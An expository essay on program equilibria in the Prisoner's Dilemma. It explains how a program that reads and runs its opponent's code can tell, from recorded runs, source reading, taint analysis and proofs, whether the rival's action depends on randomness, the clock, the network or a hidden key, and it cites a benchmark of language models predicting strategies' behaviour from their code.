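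One run can still be enough if the reader records more than the result. Suppose the reader runs the rival in an interpreter that logs each extra input the rival reads, and the rival returns C without reading any. By the reasoning behind the identical-inputs lemma, any other run on the same source takes the same steps and also returns C, because the rival never reads anything that could differ between runs.

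A record of one run is enough to show whether a program accessed a value, because access is an event within that run. It takes at least two runs to see whether the program's behavior depends on the value, because dependence concerns what would happen if the value were different.

The programs with shared randomness in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* use this idea. They run other programs through a function called *apply\**, which returns the other program's action, or a special symbol, R, if that program reads its private random numbers. In the paper's example machine model, the function returns R whenever the program loads, compares or does arithmetic on a memory cell that holds those numbers. Passing the numbers to another program doesn't count as reading them, because the program can pass a pointer to them without looking at them. The function checks whether the program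 reads the numbers, rather than whether its action depends on them, because dependence is undecidable, as explained earlier.

The result of apply\* never depends on the private random numbers, even when the program's action does. Until a program first reads those numbers, all its runs are identical. So either every run reads them and apply\* returns R, or no run reads them and every run returns the same action.

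In Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's setup, a simulation returns R instead of an action that results from private randomness. This lets programs punish opponents that randomise privately. It also avoids correlation between simulations. If programs could see the actions, every simulation would use the same private numbers, so the simulated actions would be correlated in a way that the official actions are not.

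A reader that wants to rely on one run should watch all four extra inputs, not only random numbers. Here is a rival for which the record is more useful than the source alone:

```
if 'run(' in text:
    play('C')
else:
    play('C' if random() < 0.5 else 'D')
```

This rival's source calls `random()`, and the rival tosses a coin against CooperateBot. But it plays C against the three-line reader without calling `random()`, because the reader's source contains `run(`. One recorded run therefore establishes the rival's official action against the reader, even though the rival isn't self-contained.

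The record has to cover every way a program can get an extra input. A program can estimate the time without calling `hour()`, for example by letting a second thread count while the first one works. A rival might also try to detect that it is being recorded, perhaps by noticing that it runs more slowly. But to act on this, it has to read some input that differs when it is recorded, and a complete record would include that input.

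Computing limits need a separate check because they can change the outcome even if the rival program reads nothing. The official run must allow at least as many steps as the trial run used.

### When the record raises a false alarm

The earlier example of a program that accesses the clock without depending on it looks like this in code:

```
log(hour())
play('C')
```

The record shows that the program read the clock, as it would for an opponent that defects after noon. A check that accepts only records without clock readings would reject both programs.

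Such caution can lower a reader's payoff. Suppose a reader that defects as soon as its opponent reads an extra input meets an ε-grounded bot with ε = 0.05. The bot starts by drawing a random number, so the reader defects. Like DefectBot, it then earns only 1.2 on average, while the three-line reader would earn 3. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* use the shared random sequence to decide when to stop simulating, which avoids this problem because apply\* monitors only the private sequence.

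A finer method, *taint analysis*, marks a chosen input and everything the program computes from it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used it to measure how much programs written by language models examine their opponents. They marked the parameter that holds the opponent's code, then traced it through assignments, function calls and conditional statements. A reader could also mark the clock. In the program above, the mark reaches the log but not the action or any condition that controls the action, so the reader can ignore the alarm.

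The analysis has to include conditions as well as assignments. Consider this rival:

```
a = 'C'
if hour() >= 12:
    a = 'D'
play(a)
```

In a morning run, this rival stores nothing computed from the clock in `a`, so a method that followed only assignments would clear it even though it defects every afternoon. Raising an alarm whenever a marked value decides a branch catches this rival, but also flags programs whose branches all lead to the same action. Any method that always finishes and never misses a dependence will raise some false alarms, because whether a dependence exists is undecidable in general.

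A proof can sometimes show that an alarm is false. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety property of one program is equivalent to checking a single-run property of k copies running side by side. One can therefore show that a rival's action does not depend on the clock by proving that two copies of the rival, given the same opponent but different clocks, can never finish with different actions.

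Farzan and Vandikas point out that the order in which the copies take their steps makes a big difference to the proof. Suppose we add `log(hour())` as the first line of the bracket-counting rival from earlier. If one copy finishes before the other starts, the proof has to describe the result of the whole loop, which means dealing with the Collatz process. If the copies take turns, one pass through the loop each, the proof needs only the fact that `n` and `steps` are equal in both copies after every pass, which is easy to see because both do the same arithmetic. Their tool, Weaver, searches for a convenient order and a proof at the same time.

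### What reading the source adds

Reading an opponent's source code can reveal extra inputs before the first run and show which further runs are worth making. If the opponent plays `'C' if hour() < 12 else 'D'`, the hour can take 24 values, but runs at hours 11 and 12 are enough to show both cases. Without the source, the reader wouldn't know that the hour mattered.

Predicting the rival's action only by reading its code is less reliable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. Language models read each strategy's code, which averages 76 lines, and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

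The best model tested in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on code without comments or informative class names. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string reduced this to 84.2%. Models that don't reason at length by default did much better when asked to think step by step, with Mistral Small, for example, rising from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Newer models may well do better, but even a small error rate matters if the reader could get the exact action by running the rival.

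Accuracy was significantly lower on the 85 strategies that use randomness, and the labels may be part of the reason. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe running each strategy for ten rounds, and mention neither repeated matches nor fixed random seeds. A strategy that defects with probability 0.1 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its label depends on chance. Labels from two separate runs would agree only about 55% of the time, and even a perfect reader of the code could predict a new label correctly only 65% of the time.

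One match is enough to label some random strategies correctly. For example, a strategy that cooperates after cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection will always cooperate with an opponent that never defects.

SPARC tests a harder task than looking for extra inputs. The bracket-counting rival's action would be hard to predict by reading its code, but it is easy to see that the program uses only its opponent's text. A hostile author can make extra inputs harder to find, for example by storing a call to the clock as scrambled text and decoding it during the run. The record would still show the call when it happened.

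Reading and running therefore work well together. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* combines them for a related purpose. A language model reads an opponent's code and writes a response, and the system then runs unit tests on that response to catch errors.

### A procedure and five rivals

A reader's author who can test by hand can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the source. Run the rival on the exact text that will be submitted, including comments, and start again after any edit. Check that the rival's author can't change the rival either.
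2. Read the rival's code for extra inputs, and for names that the code uses but never defines.
3. Run the rival and record everything it reads and how many steps it takes.
4. Accept the result if the rival read no extra input, or if everything it read will have the same value in the official run. In both cases, the official run must allow enough steps.
5. If the rival read an input that might change, rerun it with other values of that input and keep everything else the same. Accept the result if every possible value gives the same action, or if a proof covers the values that are too many to try.
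6. Otherwise, decline to rely on the result. Choose the action that does best on average, given how likely each of the rival's actions is.

A submitted program can follow the same steps during play if the rules let it record what its opponent reads and neither program has to wait for the other.

Here is how the procedure works when the three-line reader faces five short rivals. In each case, the trial run returns C.

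| Rival | Code | Extra input in the record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | `play('C' if 'run(' in text else 'D')` | None | Accept |
| Random | `play('C' if random() < 0.9 else 'D')` | The number 0.42 | Decline |
| Clock-reading | `play('C' if hour() < 12 else 'D')` | The hour, 10 | Accept if the official run is before noon |
| Network-reading | `play('C' if 'peace' in fetch(page) else 'D')` | The text of the page | Decline unless both runs use the same copy |
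| Secretly keyed | `play('C' if len(text) % 2 == key else 'D')` | The reader's guess, 1 | Decline unless the real key is known |

The self-contained rival looks only for `run(` in its opponent's text. The record is clean, so C is the official action.

For the random rival, reading the code is more useful than running it. The code sets the probability of cooperation at 0.9, and rerunning it can't give a more accurate figure. Always predicting C is right 90% of the time, while copying the result of one trial run is right only 82% of the time. If the code were hidden, the author would have to estimate the probability from repeated runs.

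One run of the clock-reading rival is enough if the official run follows within the hour. The record shows that the rival read the hour as 10, and its action doesn't change until noon, which is more than an hour away. If the official run is set for the afternoon, the author can rerun the rival with the clock set to that time, and will get D. If nobody has announced a time, the author can only estimate how likely each action is, because runs at 11 and 12 return different ones.

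The author can test the network-reading rival by giving it a page without the word "peace", and will see it defect. Fetching the real page again shows only its current contents. The trial result is safe to use if the referee records the page and replays it in the official run. Otherwise, its safety depends on who can edit the page. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival's author who controls the page can remove the word after the trial run and earn 5 instead of 3 against a program that copies the C from that run.

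The keyed rival can't run until `key` has a value, and the published code never defines one. The two possible keys give different actions, so the author needs the real one.

The rival's author could make a secret harder to spot by moving this calculation to a private server and publishing a program that sends `text` there and plays the reply. The record would then show a network request and a reply, but no key. Even if every rerun returned C, the official run might not, because the server's owner can change the reply.
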